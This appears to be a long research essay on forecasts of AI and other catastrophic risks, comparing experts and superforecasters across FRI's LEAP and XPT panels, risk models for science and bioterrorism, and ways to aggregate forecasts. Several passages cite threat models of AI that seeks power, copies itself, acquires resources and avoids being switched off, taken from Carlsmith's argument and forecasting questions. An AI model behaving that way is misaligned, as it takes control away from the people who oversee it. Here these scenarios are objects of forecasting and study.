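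FRI then asked about a far larger event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Panelists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. These are the experts' medians:

| Catastrophe from AI by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

FRI's post gives the superforecasters' median for the smaller event but not for catastrophe, where the XPT had found a wide gap between the groups.

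FRI describes the risk as about five times as high if progress is rapid. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than 12.

In the rapid scenario, the medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year afterwards. Experts may think that a civilization that survives the first decades of advanced AI will have learned to control it. They may also have raised their long-run figures too little, a common mistake among forecasters in Tetlock's 1997 survey.

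If the experts' forecast for moderate progress would fall between their forecasts for the other two scenarios, their overall forecast for 2100 is between 2% and 10%. The AI experts in the XPT gave 12%. A narrower range would require a forecast for the moderate scenario and a probability for each scenario, but the question in the first wave did not measure those probabilities.

The panel also forecast catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid AI progress, the experts' median forecast for 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some panelists said AI was becoming so involved in every kind of danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others saw large risks that had little to do with AI.

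Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. In the rapid scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades.

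That is modest growth for a world where AI surpassed the best humans twenty years earlier. The experts may expect regulation, physical limits or other obstacles to hold growth back. They may also have imagined a weaker AI than the scenario describes, in which case their 10% forecast of catastrophe would also apply to that weaker AI.

### The record so far

In Wave 4, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict AI's best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, reaching the median expert's end-of-2030 forecast years early.

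A reader's comment under the post makes the jump look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The best earlier models had solved one each, but between them they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI systems. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The result was still well above the median forecast for 2026, which amounts to about two problems.

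In Wave 8, panelists forecast METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take human experts. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI had made most of the progress the experts expected for 2026, with more than seven months of the year left. The survey stayed open for three more days, so some panelists may have answered after hearing about the Mythos result.

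Panelists also predicted when the horizon would reach 8 hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' two forecasts together imply a sudden slowdown. The horizon would double about every seven months as it grew from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, then only every two and a half to three years until it reached 8 hours in 2030. The superforecasters' answers imply doubling every 10 to 20 months after 2026. The experts may have expected such a slowdown, but it seems more likely that many of them never worked out what the current trend implied.

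The same mistake appeared in Epoch AI's survey on AI progress in 2025. The median forecast was far off on only one benchmark, the cybersecurity test Cybench, where it was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents who explained their answers had not extended the existing trend.

FRI concludes from the LiveCodeBench Pro result that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress, and notes that experts in the XPT also underestimated progress on benchmarks. The METR result adds some support. All of this evidence is about test scores, though, and experts could underestimate those while being right about how slowly AI changes the economy. Many of LEAP's questions about work, electricity and other effects of AI will not resolve until 2027 or 2030.

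Another event the panel was asked about nearly happened well before its deadline. In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI did not count this as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

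### Good Judgment's objection

FRI also runs ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast future events. According to Epoch AI, the test has two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, while FRI generates dataset questions automatically from sources such as financial databases. In Wave 5, published on 23 February 2026, panelists predicted when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

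In its summary, FRI called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them expected AI to win early because of how the test works:

- The superforecasters' score comes from a single round in 2024. AI systems answer different questions, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty.
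- Many questions are about weather, sports or finance, where AI benefits from fast access to data.
- FRI tests several AI systems every two weeks. One respondent wrote that, with enough attempts, one of them would eventually beat the score by chance.

FRI included concerns like these in its full report, but wrote in the summary only that people debated the milestone's significance. Good Judgment is right that this matters, because someone can expect AI to pass a test soon because they think the test is flawed, and it is misleading to call that person bullish about AI. FRI reported the dates themselves correctly.

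Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, companies and other organizations, so it has a commercial interest in the question. It also helped FRI recruit the superforecasters for LEAP. Its objection rests on passages it quotes from FRI's report, so readers can judge the objection without trusting the company.

FRI does not seem to have replied directly, but in July 2026 it published results that were even less favorable to superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between a system from Cassi AI and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Panelists had predicted that AI would beat superforecasters, not just match them, in 2028 or later, and FRI warns that the ranking may change as more questions resolve. Still, AI came close to winning about two years before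 even the superforecasters expected it to win.

Market questions are a weak test of whether AI has caught up, because AI systems can see the market's current price and copy it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed the results up to 11 August 2026 and found that no forecaster had beaten the market price, after correcting for the 527 forecasters that FRI had tested. Without that correction, if all 527 were only as good as the market, about 26 would appear to beat it by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The two that came closest to beating the market were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median.

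FRI plans to have superforecasters answer a new round of questions in fall 2026, which will provide a more recent human score to compare AI systems against.

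## Two risk calculations that use panel forecasts

The gap between superforecasters' and experts' forecasts can change whether speeding up science seems worthwhile. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that it would help someone engineer a pandemic sooner. Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, calls the XPT forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating this danger, though he doesn't assume they are correct.

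### Is faster science worth the risk?

The model compares the world as it is with one where science stops for a year. Stopping would delay the start of what Clancy calls the time of perils, when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. Once that period begins, everyone has an extra annual chance *d* of dying in an engineered pandemic. But stopping would also leave future people with somewhat lower incomes and worse health.

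He introduces the trade-off with a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. The child is born as the danger begins, and only the grandchild benefits from the extra science. If each life has value *U*, one more year of danger costs 2*dU*, because a child who dies will never have the grandchild. A year of science raises the value of the grandchild's life by about 0.125% through income and 0.261% through health. Science is therefore worth the risk if

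$$2dU < (0.00125 + 0.00261)\,U, \quad\text{or}\quad d < 0.19\%$$

The full model adds delays. Discoveries take about 74 years to improve the average person's life, with 20 years to become technology and 54 to spread around the world. The danger starts after only 15 years, because a virus released in one country soon reaches the others. Clancy also assumes a 2% chance each year that something like transformative AI makes past trends useless as a guide, so there is a 22% chance that the trends still hold when the benefits arrive. With his more realistic model of health, the break-even value of *d* is 0.13%.

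To estimate *d*, he starts with forecasts of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 4% and the biology experts' was 10.25%. He adjusts for the chance that AI or another catastrophe transforms the world first, then fits a model in which the risk jumps in about 2037. He uses the forecasts of larger disasters to estimate how many people would die.

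| | Superforecasters | Biology experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra annual risk of death per person | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Annual risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of a dollar spent on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |

The values in the last row are relative to giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Without any danger from engineered pandemics, the figure would be 69. The experts' mortality figure is equivalent to repeating the COVID-19 deaths of 2021 every two and a half years, but is less than a third of the break-even value. If the calculation leaves out extinction, faster science is worthwhile whichever group is right.

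Extinction changes this because it would also destroy whatever comes after the current era. If that future has value *V*, and the annual extinction risk is *dₓ*, an extra year of danger costs

$$d_x \times \frac{0.02}{1 - 0.98(1-d_x)} \times V \approx d_x V$$

On the superforecasters' figures, the benefits of a year of science are worth about 0.03 years, or 11 days, of the world's present welfare. Dividing 0.03 by the extinction risk based on their figures gives a break-even value of about 19,000 years, so science is worth the risk unless the future is worth more than about 19,000 years of present welfare. On the experts' figures, the break-even value is 95 years.

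Many people who expect humanity to survive the next few decades would value its future at more than 95 years of the present. Valuing it at 95 years requires discounting future welfare by about 1.4% a year, while valuing it at 19,000 years requires a rate of 0.05%. US government guidance from 2023 used 1.1% for the most distant effects. At that rate, pausing science would be worthwhile if the experts' forecasts were right, but not if the superforecasters' were.

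This conclusion depends on very few people's forecasts, because Clancy took those for the worst pandemics from the post-tournament survey, which only seven biology experts answered.

Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right. He notes that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Those most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, by 2100, compared with 0.01% among the least worried. He takes this as a sign that the most worried group is pessimistic in general.

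He also cites a 2014 report in which experts forecast biological attacks from 2013 to 2022. The midpoints of their ranges add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened. This is weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, because an expected total of 2.75 would still leave a 24% chance of one attack or none.

Even if the experts are right, faster science might not increase the danger. The necessary discoveries may already exist, in which case a pause would come too late. Faster science might also produce defenses sooner and shorten the dangerous period. Clancy gives each possibility a 50% chance, which leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk (25% × 50% × 50%). He recommends speeding up science and separately funding work to reduce biological risks.

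### A bioterrorism estimate and its reviewers

The experts and superforecasters who reviewed *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* disagreed much less as groups, but each reviewer was very unsure. Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wanted to estimate how many deaths might follow if AI systems passed certain tests of biological ability. He considered only epidemics that individuals or very small groups start on purpose.

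The estimate multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with various levels of education
- the share who could do the technical work
- the share who would avoid being caught or stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Breaking the problem up like this lets a critic object to one number without rejecting the whole estimate. It also shows how changes combine. If AI made attacks easier and this tempted more people to try, the two effects on the risk would multiply.

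Six experts and five superforecasters gave their own figures for the model, and could then give a final judgment that differed from its result. The table compares Righetti's results with the reviewers' medians, with 90% ranges in parentheses. The AI scenario assumes that AI gives another 10% of people with science degrees the necessary laboratory skills and helps with planning, and that it has no new safeguards.

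| | Righetti | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual chance, AI scenario | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Deaths per year, AI scenario | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

For some of the six quantities, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's. The ranges also widened at each stage, typically spanning a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths.

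The superforecasters were not consistently more optimistic than the experts. Their range for how many people would try an attack was higher than Righetti's. But the broad agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because the reviewers had read a draft with his figures and reasoning before giving their own, and they could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's responses.

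The death figures in the table are medians of lopsided ranges. If Righetti's baseline range follows a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of high values, its mean is about four times its median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year instead of 2,000. The mean is more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it includes the small chance of a very large number of deaths.

### Four ways to combine forecasts

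Combining different people's forecasts also requires choosing between a median and a mean. FRI usually reports the median, which made the XPT's forecasts more accurate and which one careless answer can't easily distort. But the median doesn't reflect how high the high forecasts are. If five people say 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 5% and 50%, the median is 0.4%, and it would still be 0.4% if the last two had both said 1%. A median of everyone in the XPT would also depend on recruitment, since far more superforecasters than AI experts estimated the risk of extinction from AI.

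To give the two groups equal weight, one can combine their medians of 0.38% and 3%. **The arithmetic mean** is

$$\frac{0.38\% + 3\%}{2} = 1.69\%$$

**The geometric mean of odds** multiplies the two groups' odds and takes the square root:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0038}{0.9962} \times \frac{0.03}{0.97}} \approx 0.0109$$

Odds of 0.0109 correspond to a probability of 1.07%.

The arithmetic mean is right if one group's forecast is correct and nobody knows which. The risk then has a 50% chance of being 0.38% and a 50% chance of being 3%, so the overall risk is 1.69%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a similar case, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the reader can't tell whom to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%.

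The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if each forecast is treated as a judgment with some evidence and some error in it. Another advantage is that if both groups learn something that multiplies their odds by ten, their combined odds also rise tenfold, so it doesn't matter whether they combine their forecasts before or after updating.

With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Updating the average of 1.69% gives 14.7%, while updating the two forecasts and then averaging them gives 13.6%. The results match only if, when averaging the updated forecasts, the reader also gives more weight to the experts, who thought the new evidence more likely.

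On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds had a slightly better Brier score (0.130) than the median (0.134) or the arithmetic mean (0.138). But we can learn little from those questions about how to combine forecasts of very rare events, where one extremely low forecast can pull the geometric mean far below the other forecasts. Combining 3% with one in a trillion gives about one in six million, and a single forecast of 0% makes the result zero.

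**Weighting by record** gives more influence to forecasters who have been more accurate, which works well if the record covers similar questions. In the XPT, however, the groups tied overall, the experts did better on AI, and short-run accuracy had no clear relationship with forecasts of extinction. Someone could reasonably give the experts a quarter of the weight, for an average of 1.04%, or three quarters, for an average of 2.35%. The difference between these averages is much smaller than the difference between the groups.

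### Why high forecasts matter most for expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size, so averaging two estimates of expected harm is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The higher forecast dominates that mean. The experts' forecast contributes 1.5 of the 1.69 percentage points. The mean would fall only to 1.5% if the superforecasters had said zero, but would rise to 3.19% if the experts had said 6%.

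The effect is larger in Clancy's model, where the experts' extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. The first and last rows of this table are his results, and the other rows come from applying each method to his extinction and mortality figures.

| Forecast used | Annual extinction risk | Break-even value of the future, in years of today's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 19,000 |
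| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0019% | 1,500 |
| Average with three quarters of the weight on superforecasters | 0.0058% | 490 |
| Equal average | 0.0115% | 230 |
| Experts | 0.0229% | 95 |

Someone who is 75% confident in the superforecasters should therefore act on a risk about 36 times as high as their estimate. Even a 6% weight on the experts' figure, which allows for Clancy's other two doubts, would contribute a risk nine times the superforecasters' estimate. Any chance that faster science prevents extinction would offset some of this risk. Clancy declines to do this calculation because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond historical experience. That is a reasonable doubt about the value of the distant future, but it doesn't justify giving the less likely forecast no weight.

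### Do 1% and 20% call for the same policy?

One argument for ignoring the disagreement is that a 1% risk of extinction is already intolerable. An airline would ground a plane whether its chance of crashing was 1% or 20%. On this view, governments should take the danger seriously at either figure, and arguing about the exact number only delays them.

The reply is that grounding a plane is cheap compared with a crash, while some measures against extinction would be very expensive. Suppose a policy removes a fraction *r* of the risk and costs a fraction *c* of what the catastrophe would destroy. If the risk is *p*, the policy is worth its cost when

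$$p \times r > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{r}$$

A policy that halves the risk at a cost of 0.1% is justified if the risk is above 0.2%, so it passes at both 1% and 20%. If it costs 5%, the risk has to be above 10%, so it passes at 20% but not at 1%. The first argument therefore works for low-cost measures but not for ones like stopping a whole field of research for years.

The same test applies to the XPT's figures. The policy that costs 0.1% passes with either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%. If it cost 0.5%, the risk would have to exceed 1% to justify it. Of the two forecasts, only the experts' is high enough. The arithmetic mean of the two is also high enough, and the geometric mean of their odds gives a risk just above 1%.

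Clancy's recommendation to fund biological safety separately can make sense under either group's forecasts, but whether to pause science depends on which group is right. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also favors targeted safeguards, which it compares to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. It argues that tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would call for action, but that governments would still have to weigh them against other public health priorities. Much more expensive restrictions could be worthwhile at the top of Righetti's range for the AI scenario, which is about 300,000 deaths a year.

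## Explanations of the gap between experts and superforecasters

Experts usually give higher forecasts of disaster than superforecasters. The table compares the two groups on six questions. The first five rows show medians, while the last shows averages and takes its right-hand figure from the educated generalists in Tetlock's survey.

| Panel | Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
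| XPT, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| XPT, 2022 | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| XPT, 2022 | Nuclear weapons cause a catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Nuclear panel, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI drives an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 0.9 |
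| Tetlock's survey, 1997 | Someone uses a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years | 11% | 18% | 0.6 |

The 2025 panel on AI and epidemics found no clear gap either. A good explanation has to account for these cases as well as the wide gap on AI.

### Do worried people become experts?

Someone who thinks a technology might destroy humanity has an unusually strong reason to study it. If this selection causes the gap, experts in a subject should worry about it more than experts in other subjects do, and experts sampled from the whole profession should worry less than those who volunteer.

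The XPT only partly supports the idea that experts gave higher estimates because people who worry about a risk choose to study it. AI experts were very worried about AI, but nuclear experts were no more worried about nuclear catastrophe than experts in other fields were, so their choice of specialty can't explain why their estimates were higher than the superforecasters'. General concern about existential risk might explain it, since many more of the experts than the superforecasters had ties to effective altruism.

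LEAP has a broader sample, since FRI invited most of its experts instead of asking for volunteers. In 2026, LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Selection would account for about a fifth of the gap between the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters if the median overall forecast were 10%, and could account for all of it if that forecast were 2%.

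Even that wide range assumes that the two studies asked the same thing, and they didn't:

- **Conditions:** LEAP's forecasts assume a particular speed of AI progress. The XPT's don't.
- **Date:** AI improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, which probably raised forecasts and could hide some of the effect of a less worried sample.
- **Wording:** The XPT's organizers wrote about three pages defining a catastrophe caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute describes LEAP's event both as "directly caused by AI" and as "AI-related", and the second phrase could cover more disasters.
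- **Procedure:** XPT participants debated for months, while LEAP panelists answer alone.

Results from other panels count against selection as a general explanation. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave lower probabilities of nuclear use than generalists, although people who fear nuclear war presumably had as much reason to study it then as now. LEAP's experts gave a slightly lower probability of an AI disaster that kills 50 people than its superforecasters did. If experts simply saw AI as more dangerous, they should have given a higher probability.

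Selection can also affect superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to join the XPT because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real. The most worried experts may have stayed away too, because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing a risk than forecasting it. Both absences would make the gap in the XPT smaller than the real one. Karger was less concerned about the missing experts, since the XPT's expert forecasts were close to those in earlier surveys.

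A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s announcement suggests another selection effect: superforecasters already forecast as a hobby, but experts who agree to spend months debating catastrophic risk with strangers must be unusually open to strange ideas. The commenter suggested giving all participants a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison. FRI could do both, but neither would show whether open-minded people are wrong about AI.

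### Base rates and mechanisms

If the groups disagree because superforecasters start from base rates and experts start from causal mechanisms, their forecasts should differ mainly when history is a poor guide to the future.

Astral Codex Ten finds that experts and superforecasters in the XPT agreed more on questions where they could extrapolate from past events. The two groups made similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, which can be estimated from past declarations. They disagreed about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, where there are no past catastrophes to extrapolate from.

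The superforecasters' views on economic growth are more direct evidence of how they think. Ajeya Cotra's model estimates when people will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. XPT participants forecast some of its inputs, including the price of computing and spending on the largest training runs. With the superforecasters' median forecasts and Cotra's own estimate of how much computing the AI would need, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. But when FRI asked superforecasters directly for the chance of transformative AI by then, their median was 3.75%. FRI defined transformative AI in that question as world economic output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in one year.

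The superforecasters' own inputs, when put into a model, implied a probability about nine times as high as the one they gave. They may have rejected Cotra's estimate of the computing required, or thought that affordable computing isn't enough to build such an AI. They may also have noticed that the world economy has never grown anywhere near that fast.

The superforecasters also expected the inputs to Cotra's model to change slowly. Their figures move the model's median date to about 2090, compared with 2050 in Cotra's 2020 estimate and 2040 in her 2022 estimate. By the time FRI published the comparison, the price of computing power was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

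Superforecasters' training may encourage their caution about predicting catastrophe. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), replying to criticism by Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, explain that the superforecasting program was meant to help intelligence analysts and therefore needed questions that resolved quickly. It aimed to catch as many real events as possible with few false alarms. Taleb wants warnings of disasters that could bring down a whole system, even if most of the warnings are false. An expert who shares Taleb's aim could give a higher probability than a superforecaster from the same evidence. In principle, a probability shouldn't depend on which mistake is worse, but people who have spent years avoiding one kind of mistake may struggle to drop the habit.

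FRI's 2023 study of AI risk suggests that much of the disagreement is about speed. Its 22 participants were either concerned about AI or skeptical that it posed much danger this century. The concerned group at first gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.1%. But over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the skeptics gave 30%. If the skeptics' risk were spread evenly over that period, the chance in the 77 years to 2100 would be

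$$1 - (1 - 0.30)^{77/1000} \approx 2.7\%$$

They gave a figure 27 times lower, so they seem to have expected nearly all the danger to come after 2100. The comparison is rough, because the 1,000-year question also included outcomes less severe than an existential catastrophe, such as AI causing the human population to halve and wellbeing to drop sharply.

The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. LEAP's superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than its experts do. If superforecasters still expect slow change, they must expect it after such AI exists, either in how soon people hand it control of important systems or in how well institutions respond.

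Base rates explain less of the gap between experts and superforecasters on nuclear war. Both groups on the 2024 panel had the same historical record since 1945 to draw on, but their median forecasts differed by a factor of five.

### Do superforecasters know too little about AI?

Superforecasters may have given low forecasts of AI risk because they didn't understand AI. If so, those who know more about AI should be more worried, and the others should become more worried as they learn about it.

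The superforecasters' record on AI gives some support to this view. They underestimated benchmark scores by more than the experts did, and McCluskey found that many of them dismissed recent progress as hype. They made similar errors outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was about $65 million. GPT-4 had already cost $63 million, according to a leak cited by Astral Codex Ten. Superforecasters expected a machine to pass for a human in a demanding version of the Turing test in 2060, while experts expected this in 2045. By 2023, GPT-4 was close to passing, according to Astral Codex Ten.

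Learning about AI did not make the XPT's superforecasters more worried. Before any discussion, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, both medians had fallen, to 0.38% and 3%, and the experts' had fallen by more. Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris against reading much into this, because participants influenced one another and growing public attention to AI safety may have reassured the experts. If McCluskey's impression of these particular experts was right, the superforecasters may also have had little to learn from them.

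The 2023 study is a better test of whether poor engagement explains the gap, since participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI alone. Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but the groups moved only a little closer and were still about 20 percentage points apart. He therefore rejects this explanation, though he admits that readers may judge the discussions differently. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can show that well-informed skeptics exist but not how a typical superforecaster would respond after spending as long on the subject.

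Other skilled forecasters have given much higher figures. In 2022, thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record in public competitions, answered the question "What's your probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe?" Their combined answer was 25%. APS-AI is advanced, planning and strategically aware AI, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at important tasks, makes plans and understands what it would gain by having power over people.

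This estimate and the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% are for different events. An AI could take over without killing 10% of humanity, and people could use AI to kill that many without losing control of it. Samotsvety's question also assumes that no catastrophe comes before APS AI exists. These differences could explain some of the twelvefold gap, but probably not all of it.

Samotsvety's members may have known more about AI than the XPT's superforecasters and thought about its risks for longer. But they published their forecasts on effective altruism's main forum, and may have studied AI because it worried them. We therefore can't tell how much of their 25% comes from knowledge and how much from selection. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement points out that Samotsvety and Metaculus both did well in a 2023 forecasting contest and are both more worried about AI than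 the average superforecaster, but admits that the sample is tiny and that people with similar views tend to belong to the same communities.

A 2023 study by Good Judgment points the other way. It asked 21 superforecasters to review a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and to forecast each premise of its argument. Carlsmith's premises are that, by 2070:

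1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, of more than $1 trillion.
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost control of its future.
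6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith first gave the six steps of his argument probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the ones before it. Their product is about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was well below his, even though they had read the whole argument. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that superforecasters are less worried only because they haven't heard the reasons to worry, though reading one report doesn't make someone an expert.

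Unfamiliarity with AI also doesn't explain the gap on nuclear war. It explains the superforecasters' errors about AI progress better than it explains their low forecasts of catastrophe.

### Forecasts that nobody will check

In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues describe existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback". In their 2025 article on the XPT, they favor the explanation that when feedback is slow, forecasters look for evidence that confirms what they already think. If so, people should agree about the near future and disagree more about later dates.

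FRI found that the XPT forecasters most worried about AI and those least worried agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. The panel on AI and epidemics also fits this pattern of short-run agreement, since it asked about 2028 and found no clear gap between experts and superforecasters.

In Tetlock's 1997 survey, specialists and generalists disagreed less about whether nuclear weapons would be used within 100 years than within 10, even though people's views on deterrence predicted their forecasts more strongly at longer horizons. Theories seemed to matter more when feedback was further off, but the two groups' long-range forecasts were closer because they held similar theories.

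A lack of feedback can make two groups' forecasts diverge only if the groups already lean in different directions. It doesn't explain why experts lean toward high forecasts and superforecasters toward low ones, so one of the other explanations must be at least partly right.

Two results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. The nuclear experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every kind of war by 2030, which was only six years away. In FRI's 2023 study, the concerned group and the skeptics disagreed much less about the next 1,000 years than about this century, although nobody will check a 1,000-year forecast.

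The same study looked for early events that might settle the argument. Karger says that the best single question resolving by 2030 would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. One candidate was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The expected change is small because the skeptics didn't expect to see such evidence by 2030, not because they would ignore it.

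People who reason carelessly about the distant future would probably expect early events to change their forecasts little, but so would people who reason carefully and think the outcome depends on things that haven't happened yet. To tell them apart, researchers could promise some forecasters that a panel will examine their reasoning next month, then check whether their forecasts for 2100 move closer together.

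### Percentages and odds

The last explanation is that the two groups disagree partly about how to use small numbers. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%. Many people who work on the subject consider 15% very pessimistic.

FRI found out how much the format matters when it surveyed the public for comparison with the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates, recruited through the survey site Prolific, for the probability of various disasters as percentages. It then went back to people from the same sample and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time it first showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including:

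- 1 in 2, the chance that a coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000, the lifetime chance of dying from lightning
- 1 in 10 million, the chance that a random newborn becomes US president

These were the median answers:

| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

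The percentages that members of the public gave fall between the medians of the XPT's superforecasters and experts. Although these answers seem reasonable, people abandoned them when the question changed, so the percentages may not have reflected much of a belief.

The Forecasting Research Institute made two changes at once, asking for odds instead of percentages and giving examples of low-probability events, and readers of its announcement disagreed about which mattered. One thought the format did, because people usually see percentages between about 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and see odds when they read about lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is possible but very unlikely might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds. Another reader thought the examples were more important, because a list of tiny probabilities encourages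 people to give a tiny answer.

One reader proposed two tests of whether the low answers came from the odds format or from the rare events used as examples. The first would show the same events as percentages, so that lightning becomes 0.0003%; if the answers were still low, the examples were responsible. The second would ask for odds after ordinary examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, and low answers there would mean the format was responsible.

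In a different follow-up, which Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, FRI removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number left. This is evidence that the examples affected people's answers. It also suggests that some people who answered 1 in 30 million meant only "as unlikely as anything you can name", so their answers are no more reliable as measurements than the 2%.

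Examples can also push answers up. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The example helped because she could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does. It's much less clear how to compare lightning with extinction from AI.

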